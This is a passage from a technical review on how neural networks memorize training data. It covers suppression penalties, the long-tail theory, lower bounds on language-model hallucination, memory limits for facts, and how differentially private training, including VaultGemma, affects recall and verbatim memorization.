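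Neither result quite matches the theorem, which ties the loss in test accuracy to training examples that the model gets wrong. On CIFAR-100, the penalty left accuracy on the training images unchanged. The network probably still fitted those images, but in a way that no longer helped with similar test images. On ImageNet, training accuracy fell while test accuracy rose, which the theorem allows for an imperfect learner.

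### What the penalty suppresses

The head does not measure label memorization in Feldman's sense. On CIFAR-100, its success rate on an image had almost no correlation (0.08) with Feldman and Zhang's memorization score. A network may retain enough detail to identify an ordinary training photograph of a lobster, even though it could have labeled the photograph correctly without training on it. The penalty does reduce label memorization, though. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them, and when Becker and colleagues gave such labels to 10% of the ImageNet images, the penalty lowered training accuracy on those images but left it high on the rest.

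The penalty also moved some of the memorization to earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues applied it to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, heads attached to layers 2 to 6 predicted more of the random numbers than before. When they applied it to all 12 layers, memorization fell throughout the network but test accuracy did not improve. The 1.5-point gain therefore supports reducing memorization in the final layer, but not eliminating it from the whole network.

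The privacy benefit was small as well. At the strength that gave the best accuracy, an attack correctly identified whether an image was in the training data 62.3% of the time, down from 64.3%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

### Rare classes under a strong penalty

Becker and colleagues also trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have few training images but the test set is unchanged. They reported accuracy by the number of training images per class, as a fair test of suppression should. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images, while accuracy on larger classes sometimes improved.

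However, this run used a λ of 100,000, ten times the strength that worked best on ordinary ImageNet. The 1.5-point gain and the failure on rare classes therefore come from different settings, and the gain may be possible without the failure. Becker and colleagues report only the stronger setting for this dataset, so it is unclear whether a λ of 10,000 would have left the rare classes largely intact or harmed them too.

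A strong penalty can also lower test accuracy without reducing memorization. In a control experiment on ordinary ImageNet, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random numbers in every pass through the data, so that the head could not learn them and the penalty had no memorization to suppress. Test accuracy still fell at high values of λ. Some of the loss on rare classes may be this side effect, especially since a class with few images contributes little to the training score, and a strong penalty could easily outweigh that contribution. But a λ of 100,000 is not extreme in every setting, since it gave the best test accuracy on ImageNet when 10% of the labels were wrong. Repeating the long-tailed run at several strengths, with the reshuffled control at each, would separate this side effect from the effect of suppressing memorization.

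The threshold of 80 images is also surprisingly high for a theory about cases that appear once or a few times. The theory predicts losses on subpopulations with one photograph each, and a class of 80 photographs may contain dozens of these. But the photographs in a class usually share some features, so a network that failed only on those subpopulations should still recognize typical members of the class. The network's failure on the whole class suggests that the penalty suppressed more than the memorization of rare views.

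The experiment supports the direction of the theory's prediction, because the loss occurred in the classes with the least data. It doesn't establish how large an unavoidable loss would be.

### When less memorization helps

Suppressing memorization most clearly helps when many training labels are wrong. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that a vision transformer reached 77.2% accuracy with clean labels and 68.7% when some training images had random labels. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, the penalty substantially improved accuracy when 10% to 40% of the labels were wrong. Ordinary techniques such as weight decay gave similar improvements at 10%, so the benefit is not specific to this penalty.

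*Captured by Captions* (2025) finds that CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, strongly memorize images with incorrect or imprecise captions. Reducing memorization in the part of the model that processes text improved performance on later tasks.

Suppression may help when labels are mostly correct and classes are large, as it did on ImageNet, but not reliably. *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), an earlier study of the random-label method, reduced memorization without improving accuracy on new data. Becker and colleagues also found no improvement when they applied the penalty to a language model that sorts questions by topic.

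Less memorization can even help minority cases, if a general rule covers them. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network trained to distinguish cows from camels. If most cows in the training data stand on grass and most camels on sand, the network can label most images by the background and memorize the few cows on sand. With no training errors left to correct, it doesn't learn what a cow looks like, and it fails on new pictures of cows on sand.

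Their remedy starts with two helper networks, each trained on half of the data and tested on the other half. An image that a helper gets wrong is probably one that a network would otherwise have to memorize, so the main network's training gives it more weight. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 72.6% to 88.1%, but average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 90.4%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, and average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%.

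In these cases the network could learn a feature that the exceptions shared with the ordinary examples. A cow on sand still has the shape of a cow, so a network that has learned the shape can recognize the cow without memorizing the picture.

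## Facts that no rule predicts

Unlike pictures of cows, birthdays share no feature that a model could learn. A model trained on a million people's birthdays will guess a new person's birthday correctly about once in 365 tries, the same as a model trained on none.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines a fact as arbitrary if the one correct answer to a question about it is picked at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. Training data about other questions therefore contains no information about the answer, so a model can only store it, look it up, guess or decline to answer. Storing a birthday exactly takes about 8.5 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 365. Much of the theory uses natural logarithms, which give 5.9 nats for a birthday, with each nat equal to about 1.44 bits.

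Feldman's long-tail theorem implies that the most accurate learner has to memorize such facts. A classifier that guesses among ten labels is still right 10% of the time, but a language model that guesses a birthday produces a specific, plausible and almost certainly false claim, which researchers call a hallucination.

### Facts missing from the training data

Even a model with perfect memory will make false claims about facts that its training data doesn't contain. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves a lower bound on how often this happens. The bound applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. It also requires the model to be calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of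 the time.

For such a model, the error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know":

error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. In the paper's example, 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms are small only with a lot of data. With perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million training examples but below 8% for one million.

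The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much is missing from the data, not because the singletons themselves cause the errors. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one training example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is exactly the singleton rate. The chance that a new example's fact is missing from the data is almost the same. In Feldman's Zipf example, the share of singletons and the share of new cases from missing subpopulations are both about 17%.

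To prove the bound, Kalai and colleagues turn the language model into a classifier that accepts a claim as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. They test the classifier on an equal mixture of true claims and random false ones, and show that the model's error rate is at least about twice the classifier's. For birthdays that are missing from the data, no classifier can do better than random guessing, which gets half of the claims wrong, so the model gets nearly all of these birthdays wrong.

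They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so the bound could not be much higher. The algorithm makes hardly any errors on facts in its data. A model that fails to memorize its singletons makes errors in addition to those the bound requires.

### Declining to answer

The bound doesn't make false claims inevitable, because a model can abstain by answering "I don't know", and one that always abstains never makes a false claim. But a calibrated base model abstains only about as often as its training text does, so a model that abstains often enough to avoid errors is no longer calibrated. Training to predict text tends to correct probabilities that are systematically too high or too low, because scaling them would improve the model's predictions. Later training can weaken calibration, as with GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement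 learning but less so afterwards.

Kalai and colleagues argue that false claims persist after later training partly because developers optimize models for tests that reward guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an error or an "I don't know". Even a guess with a one-in-365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for an error. With a threshold of 90%, an error loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

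Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that a model that makes statements absent from its training data will make false ones at a comparable rate, whether or not it is calibrated. They assume that true statements are rare among plausible ones, and that all statements absent from the data are equally likely to be true. The second assumption excludes anything a model can work out from a rule, such as a drug interaction explained by a shared enzyme.

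### When memory is too small

A model loses no correct answers by abstaining on facts that are missing from its data. But to do this, it has to distinguish the facts in its data from everything else, which also takes memory. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, isolate this problem by assuming that training is optimal and that the training data contains every true fact, so any other plausible claim is false. The model gives each claim a confidence between 0 and 1 and has a limited number of bits for storing facts.

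Guo and Li proved how a model that is short of memory can get the best result under the usual training score, which penalizes confident errors heavily. The best model gives every true fact the same high confidence. It gives most false claims a confidence of zero and the rest the same confidence as the true facts. Forgetting some facts, or becoming less confident about all of them, scores worse. If a share q of false claims gets the high confidence, the model needs log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so each additional bit halves q. This follows from a more general theorem, in which the memory per fact is the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the model's confidence in true facts and its confidence in false claims.

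A simple scheme shows why this is efficient. Suppose a model stores a four-bit code for each person, computed from their birthday, and accepts any date that produces the same code. It will accept every true birthday, but also about one in sixteen wrong dates. It can't abstain on those wrong dates because nothing it has stored distinguishes them from the right one. Raising the confidence threshold for answering doesn't help, since a threshold that excludes the wrong dates also excludes the true ones.

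Guo and Li tested the theory by training small transformers, the standard type of network for language models, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, the networks gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. They used about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for their error rates and stored about two bits per parameter. When training put more weight on accepting true strings, the networks accepted many more false ones.

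Guo and Li then trained a small set of added weights in Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model, on 10,000 book numbers (ISBNs) or random ID numbers. The results were again close to the theory, at 14% to 22% above the minimum. But the model stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trained parameter, so a model's size can be a poor guide to how much memory it has for a given set of facts. Guo and Li note that common training techniques discourage memorization and so reduce this memory, which can hurt accuracy on rare facts. If their theory carries over to large models, suppressing memorization of facts could lead to confident false claims as well as gaps in knowledge.

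### What abstention buys and what it costs

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, derived a bound that also covers models that reject some true facts. Suppose a model has R nats of information per fact and accepts a share a of the true facts, which is its recall. The share of false claims it accepts is then at least

exp(−(R + h(a))/a), where h(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

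The function h is the binary entropy, which is zero at perfect recall and peaks at 0.69 when a is one half. The result holds in the limit as the share of plausible claims that are true approaches zero.

Birthdays can illustrate the formula, although 365 dates are far from that limit. Suppose a model has 3 nats per birthday, about half of what it needs to store one exactly. If it accepts every true birthday, it must also accept at least exp(−3), or about 5%, of the wrong dates, which is about 18 of the 364 for each person. If it accepts only that many and names one of the accepted dates at random, it will be right about once in 19 tries.

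If the model accepts only half of the true birthdays, the floor drops to about 0.06%. Rejecting the other half leaves 6 nats for each accepted birthday, which by itself would lower the floor to 0.25%. The entropy term accounts for the rest of the drop, because a model needs less information if it can reject whichever facts are hardest to fit in.

| Share of true facts accepted | Floor on false claims accepted, 3 nats per fact | Floor on false claims accepted, 2 nats per fact |
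|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| 75% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

The last column is for a suppression method that removes a third of the memory for facts. The model would have to reject about 18% of the true facts to bring the floor back down to 5%.

The formula's floor is too pessimistic for real birthdays at low recall. With 3 nats per person, a model could store half of all birthdays exactly, at 5.9 nats each, and accept no wrong dates. The floor is more realistic for facts with a huge number of possible answers, such as phone numbers, because storing even one exactly takes far more memory.

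Abstention can therefore greatly reduce false claims, but it also makes a model with too little memory reject true facts from its own training data. Guo and Li show that changing the confidence threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. To reduce both, a model needs more memory or an outside source. Both papers point to retrieval, in which a model looks up facts in external documents and doesn't have to store them.

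### Learning rules and facts together

Arbitrary facts also compete for memory with everything else a model learns. Xu and colleagues split the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts:

retained information = rules + arbitrary facts + excess memorization

In the leaflet example, the fact that a certain enzyme breaks down drug B helps work out many interactions, so it functions like a rule. Excess memorization is whatever someone who already has all the rules and facts could still learn from the model about its training data, such as whether the data included this leaflet.

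To test whether rules and facts compete, researchers trained small transformers on 24,704 arbitrary facts about invented entities, along with facts that follow from them by rules. A real-world example of such a rule is that a father's mother is a grandmother. The researchers varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400 but kept the number of training facts the same. Networks that had to learn more rules generally accepted more false claims about the arbitrary facts than networks of the same size with fewer rules. The problem was smaller in larger networks.

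In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) worked out mathematically when a single learner can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions well. Most labels in their training data follow a simple rule, and the rest are random, so the learner has to memorize them. A linear classifier faces an unavoidable trade-off between the two. Strong regularization (a penalty on large weights) helps it learn the rule but makes it lose the random labels, while weak regularization does the opposite.

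Learners with many more adjustable parameters can avoid this trade-off. In one calculation with 10% random labels, a suitable learner recalls every random label and still gets only 20.8% of new cases wrong. No amount of regularization would lower that error, and the best possible learner of the rule would get 20.1% wrong. But this requires the right balance in how the learner represents its inputs. If the representation favors the rule too strongly, the regularization that works best on new cases also makes the learner forget some of the facts. A developer who chooses the regularization by testing only on new cases would not notice this loss.

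Farné and colleagues also tried this on photographs, using 6,144 training images. Most were cats and dogs with correct labels, but 1,228 were cars, each labeled "cat" or "dog" at random. They trained networks without a penalty on the weights, then refitted only the last layer with penalties of different strengths. With the penalty that gave each network its best accuracy on new cats and dogs, a network with untrained random earlier layers lost many of the car labels, a trained two-layer network lost fewer, and a four-layer network still recalled all 1,228.

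So a network can learn a rule well and still recall arbitrary facts, at least on a task this small. But the experiment tested recall on the same car pictures used in training, which is easier than answering a question about a fact in new words.

### Why larger models retain rare tasks

Language models train on far more common text than rare facts, and each training step can overwrite what earlier steps stored. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why Larger Models Learn More* by training OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web text with examples of two artificial tasks, comparison and a form of addition, which used 100 tokens as symbols. The frequency of these examples ranged from roughly 1,000 per batch (the text a model processes in one training step) to one every ten batches. The researchers kept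 half of each task's 10,000 possible examples for testing.

Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they also got unseen test examples right. A lack of training alone does not explain the small models' failure, because in a simplified version of the problem, small networks did not improve even with ten times as much training. Huang and colleagues proved that in this version, a network that can hold only a limited number of features keeps those that reduce its average error the most. How much a feature reduces that error depends on how often it is useful, so features for rare tasks come last.

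They also changed the spacing of the examples without changing their overall frequency. Models that received 100 examples every 100 batches did worse than models that received one per batch. In the simplified version, small networks learned something from each group of rare examples but lost it before the next group arrived, while larger ones retained enough to build on.

To find the cause, the researchers compared the direction in which ordinary text changed a model's weights with the direction that would improve the comparison task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In a model with 20 million parameters, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the weights that the task needed. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it averaged less than 0.0001.

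These tasks follow rules, so the study doesn't measure memory for arbitrary facts. But it suggests that memorization can help a model learn a rare rule, because the model has to retain the first examples until it has seen enough to find the pattern. Huang and colleagues make this point and relate it to Feldman's argument. A suppression method that erases the traces of individual examples might then prevent a model from learning rare rules, not just rare facts. The study did not test this, and its largest model was far smaller than current commercial ones.

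### Whether less excess memorization would leave room for facts

If memory is limited, suppressing useless memorization could in principle improve recall of facts. Xu and colleagues' theory allows for this. Suppose a model can retain 4,000 nats in total and has to store 1,000 arbitrary facts. If rules take up 1,000 nats and excess memorization another 1,000, each fact gets 2 nats, and the minimum rate of false claims at perfect recall is 13.5%. Without the excess memorization, each fact would get 3 nats and the minimum would fall to 5%.

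Word-for-word memorization may take up a lot of memory. A passage of 50 tokens with a perplexity of 10 contains about 115 nats, roughly as much as 20 birthdays. Xu and colleagues' theory doesn't cover this directly, because each fact in it has only one wording, but a model can clearly lose the exact wording of a fact without losing the fact. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Ye, Feldman and Talwar, *Cram less to fit more*, which found that removing some of the training data can help a model make better use of limited memory for facts.

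Training might use the freed memory for rules or for memorizing other details instead of for facts, and the bound doesn't rule this out. When Becker and colleagues suppressed memorization in the last layer of an image classifier, some of it moved to earlier layers. Outside this theory, excess memorization is also sometimes useful. In the tasks from Brown and colleagues, a model has to retain irrelevant details of a rare example to recognize similar cases later.

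Arbitrary facts pose a further obstacle because recalling one is evidence about the training data. If a birthday appears in only one obituary, a model that reliably gives the right date must have been trained on that obituary. Suppression can remove the obituary's wording and leave the date. But if suppression also hides whether the obituary was in the training data, the model can't reliably recall the date.

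## Differentially private training and VaultGemma

Differential privacy limits how much a model can reveal about whether any one text was in its training data, so a strict guarantee prevents the model from reliably recalling a fact that appears in only one text, such as a birthday in a single obituary. Privately trained models also fail to learn facts that appear dozens or even hundreds of times, though the guarantee doesn't require this second failure.

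### The guarantee and how training meets it

The standard definition, as given by McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, compares two sets of training data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's example. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set O of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

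Epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, limits the factor by which one training example can raise the probability of any outcome. That factor is at most exp(ε), or about 2.7 when ε = 1 and 7.4 when ε = 2. Delta (δ) is roughly the probability that this guarantee fails, and developers set it extremely low. If ε and δ were both zero, no example could have any effect, and the model could not learn anything from its data.

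Developers usually meet the guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified version of the standard training method. The standard method draws a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on that batch most quickly. It changes the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times.

DP-SGD calculates a separate gradient for each example and clips it, shortening it if it exceeds a fixed length, so that no single example can push the weights further than that limit. It then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise scaled to the largest push that any one example could have made. A program called a privacy accountant works out the ε and δ for the whole training run. Every step uses some of this privacy budget, but less if each example has only a small chance of being in the batch,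 because an observer can't tell which steps used a given example.

The model still learns common knowledge because it comes from many examples. If 1,000 examples in a batch push the weights in the same direction, their combined push can be 1,000 times the limit for one example, while the noise stays the same. Larger batches also help because averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

### The cap on singletons

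The definition directly limits how well a model can recall a singleton. Let the outcome O be that the model answers a question about the fact correctly. Then

accuracy with the example ≤ exp(ε) × accuracy without it + δ

Suppose a model that never trained on the leaflet for drug A would guess the name of drug B correctly 1% of the time. With ε = 2, a model that did train on the leaflet can guess it correctly at most about 7.4% of the time, regardless of its size or training method. It would recall at most 74 of 1,000 such facts on average.

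If the fact appears in two examples, removing them one at a time applies the factor twice, so the cap is exp(4) × 1%, or about 55%. With three copies the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. Applying the definition to wrong answers gives a second limit, but for three copies that limit is an accuracy of 99.8%.

The cap also depends on how easy the answer is to guess. This table gives the lower of the two limits for ε = 2, ignoring δ:

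| Copies of the fact | Answer guessed 1% of the time | Birthday | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 93% |
| 2 | 55% | 15% | 99% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

So under the guarantee, a model could answer fairly reliably whether a patient on drug A may take drug B, but it could not reliably name drug B as the one to avoid. Both limits on accuracy are higher if the model can work out the interaction from a known enzyme.

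In Feldman's Zipf example with ten labels, guessing is right 10% of the time. With ε = 2, a learner can get at most 74% of the singletons right, which raises the error by at least 2 percentage points. With ε = 1, it can get at most 27% right, and the error rises by nearly 6 points. Guessing on all the singletons would raise the error by about 7 points.

In 2019, well before researchers applied private training to large language models, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced the accuracy of classifiers much more on under-represented groups than on others. A classifier tends to make larger errors on a small group, so the gradients from that group's examples are larger and clipping shrinks them more. The group also has fewer examples to outweigh the noise that DP-SGD adds.

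### VaultGemma

VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google released in September 2025, was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that the model's ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens as an earlier model, Gemma 2 27B. Training took 100,000 steps, each on about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly four passes over the data.

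The guarantee protects a single sequence, which may not correspond to one document or one person's data. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. If a long leaflet fills two sequences and drug B appears in both, the cap is 55% instead of 7.4%. Google also sampled some documents repeatedly, up to seven times, and each repetition counts as a separate sequence under the guarantee. A text that appears only once on the web could therefore appear often enough in the training data that the cap no longer applies. For most sources, however, Google used each document fewer than three times.

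Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the model essentially does not learn a fact found in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact if many sequences contain relevant information.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues compare VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019:

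| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |

The VaultGemma paper concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss is particularly large on trivia, but the scores are not directly comparable. The other three tests are multiple-choice, so a model can score well above zero on them by guessing. None of the tests separates rare facts from common ones. The answers to trivia questions usually appear on many web pages, so the cap on singletons can't explain most of the gap.

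### What the guarantee does to verbatim memorization

To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the text differed. VaultGemma produced neither, while every non-private Gemma model showed some memorization.

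Most passages in such a sample probably have few copies. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) instead tested 14,460 passages that appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. In one case it completed the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of characters that can't be predicted from general knowledge of language.

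These results are consistent with the guarantee, which places almost no limit on text with five copies, but they mean that differential privacy is a poor fit for the copyright problem. It most tightly restricts text that appears only once, which non-private models seldom recite anyway, and it only modestly reduced recitation of widely copied passages. A developer who mainly wants to stop a model from reciting famous books would give up the model's knowledge of rare facts for little benefit.

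Diwan and colleagues also tried 200 simple prompts, such as a common first name followed by a request for a phone number. Two of the replies contained details of real people. The researchers did not have access to the training data, so they could not tell whether VaultGemma had memorized those details.

### What more data and compute recover

McKenna and colleagues studied how much of the general loss from private training a developer can recover. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in hidden words, at 18 levels of noise and without noise. From the results they predicted the lowest loss that any amount of compute would achieve. The loss here is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better:

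| Training sequences | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 |

More data can largely offset the higher loss that comes with a strict privacy guarantee (a low ε). Except in the last row, ten times as much data lowers the loss about as much as a sixteenfold increase in ε. With a billion sequences, the loss at ε = 1 is close to the loss at ε = 16.

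With 100 million sequences and ε = 1, the best privately trained model has little more than 100 million parameters, and more compute barely helps without more data or a larger ε. In ordinary training, more compute keeps helping even at very large scales. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for the best non-private model. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, 10²³ operations and a loose ε of about 10.

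These predictions are for average loss, which is a poor measure of how well a model learns rare facts. The cap on a singleton doesn't depend on the amount of data or compute, so more data helps with a particular fact only if it includes more copies of that fact, and it also brings new singletons. The preference for small models may do further harm, since Huang and colleagues found that small models fail to learn rare tasks that larger ones learn from the same data.

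### False claims about rare topics

A private model that lacks a fact may leave it out or make something up. To find out which happens, researchers in 2026 prompted VaultGemma and four non-private models with the titles of Wikipedia articles and scored the resulting texts with FActScore. FActScore is the share of separate claims in a text that a reference source supports, and the researchers used the relevant Wikipedia articles as the source. Another language model split the texts into claims and judged each one.

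| Model | Science articles | AI articles | Random older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 39.5% | 43.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50.4% | 51.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.3% | 49.4% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2B | 51.4% | 49.6% | 29.3% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 39.1% | 27.7% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma made more unsupported claims than every other Gemma model on all three sets of articles. On science, it did no better than GPT-2 XL, and slightly worse when the researchers compared only the worst text on each topic. GPT-2 XL was not trained on any of the 231 articles, which are all newer than 2020, because its training data dates from 2019 and excluded Wikipedia. But many of the scientific topics are older than their articles, so its training data could have included other text about some of them. On AI topics, most of which did not exist in 2019, VaultGemma did far better than GPT-2 XL.

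The comparison has no perfect control. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma but is twice as large, and Gemma 3 1B is about the same size but was trained on a different mixture. VaultGemma trails both by about 11 points on science, so neither size nor data alone probably explains the gap. A proper test would train the same model on the same data with and without differential privacy, which the researchers could not afford at this scale.

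All five are base models, so later training to admit ignorance might prevent some of VaultGemma's false claims.

### Fine-tuning on new articles

The same researchers also studied private fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on sensitive data. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on the science and AI articles from the first experiment, most of which were too recent to be in its original training data. They mixed in 20,000 other Wikipedia articles that were probably in that data, and trained only a small set of added weights.

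On science, FActScore was about 2.5 points lower with ε = 8 or ε = 16 than without privacy. The private models also did worse on AI. Two other language models that judged the science texts also scored the private versions lower, one of them by less than two points. Automatic scoring may be less reliable for private models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the automatic judge's agreement with two human annotators was just under 0.5 for texts from the non-private model, but 0.23 and 0.34 for texts from the model with ε = 16.

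The researchers then counted claims that recurred in several texts on the same topic, which are more likely to reflect something the model has learned. The table gives the number of recurring supported claims for every 100 recurring unsupported ones:

| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Without privacy | 49 | 126 |
| ε = 16 | 38 | 105 |
| ε = 8 | 34 | 88 |
| Without the new articles | 35 | 89 |

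By this measure, the model with ε = 8 did no better than one that had never trained on the new articles. When prompted about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both private models repeatedly described a made-up video game. The non-private model described AlphaEvolve as a model but got its use wrong.

Fine-tuning GPT-J with differential privacy did not damage what it had already learned. All versions scored between 29.5% and 30.6% on older articles from its original training data. A developer can therefore add private training to an existing model without losing what it learned earlier, but the original training data has no privacy protection.

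### Flattened predictions

Private training seems to cause false claims partly by spreading probability over more tokens, which makes the model more likely to pick an improbable one when it writes. At each position in a text, the researchers counted how many of the most likely tokens were needed to reach a combined probability of 90%. The count was higher for the private models, and higher still with a stricter ε.

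Flatter predictions do not necessarily cause errors on their own. The private models' predictions were also flatter on older articles, but the most likely tokens stayed largely the same, and false claims did not increase. On new articles, the set of likely tokens changed more, so some of the probability went to wrong answers.

A toy model helps to explain this. The researchers invented 25,000 possible statements about people, foods and places, declared 2,000 of them true and trained a simple model on 200 examples. The model only counts which word follows which. Adding noise to all the counts, including those for pairs that never occurred, steadily increased the share of false statements it generated. Duplicating some training examples modestly reduced that share, because it concentrated probability on true statements. A model can make fewer false claims than Kalai and Vempala's lower bound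 if it is overconfident about facts in its data. Noise also makes a model miscalibrated, but in a way that doesn't reduce false claims.

The privately fine-tuned models often wrote text with lower perplexity than the non-private model did, even though less of it was true, so perplexity did not reveal the problem.

### How many repetitions a fact needs

The cap suggests that three copies of a fact should be enough with ε = 2. To find out how many a model needs in practice, the researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch (one pass through the data), and training lasted 15 epochs. There were five facts for each number of repetitions, and the researchers counted them as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%.

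Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared only once per epoch. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per epoch (900 times in all). A GPT-2 trained from scratch needed 30 appearances per epoch with ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts under stricter settings. For the pretrained model at ε = 1,311, the paper gives two different thresholds, 7 and 30 appearances per epoch. The lower one fits better with its statement that pretraining made the facts much easier to learn.

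These failures come from how DP-SGD meets the privacy guarantee, by clipping every gradient and adding noise to every weight, rather than from the guarantee itself. With ε = 13, the guarantee allows one example to make an outcome up to 440,000 times more likely, so it puts practically no limit on recall, even of a fact that appears only once. McKenna and colleagues similarly found that even ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against an attacker trying to detect whether a text was in the training data, changed the best ratio of training text to model size almost as much as ε = 1 did.

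The exact thresholds probably don't apply to large training runs. The researchers used batches of only 64 examples, so at ε = 13 the noise in each averaged update, relative to the clipping limit, was about 9,000 times as large as in VaultGemma's training. They also used only five facts at each level of repetition.

But there is evidence of the same problem in a more realistic setting. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026), in *ContinuousBench*, studied private synthetic text, which developers hope to use in place of sensitive documents. In the usual approach, developers train a model on the sensitive documents with DP-SGD, use it to generate new ones, and train other models on those. The benchmark has one set of documents about fictional creatures and another of recent news articles, so that a model can't have learned the answers from earlier training. In the main tests, about 200 or more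 documents support the answer to each question.

Ordinary synthetic text passed on much of this knowledge, but the leading private methods generally failed to, even with ε = 100. Some of the loss may occur when the model writes the new documents, so the result doesn't directly measure what DP-SGD lets a model learn. Liu and colleagues argue that a private method should not have to recover facts found in only one record, but that a reasonable privacy guarantee should not erase facts found in hundreds of independent records.

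Better methods could therefore recover much of what private models now lose on repeated facts, but not on singletons. To improve recall of singletons, a developer would have to weaken the privacy guarantee or add copies. If the leaflet is public and contains nothing private, including it in many sequences harms no one's privacy, and the cap soon stops mattering. The developer would still need to know in advance that the leaflet is worth repeating, and with current methods a few copies may not be enough.

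## Removing memorization from a trained model's weights

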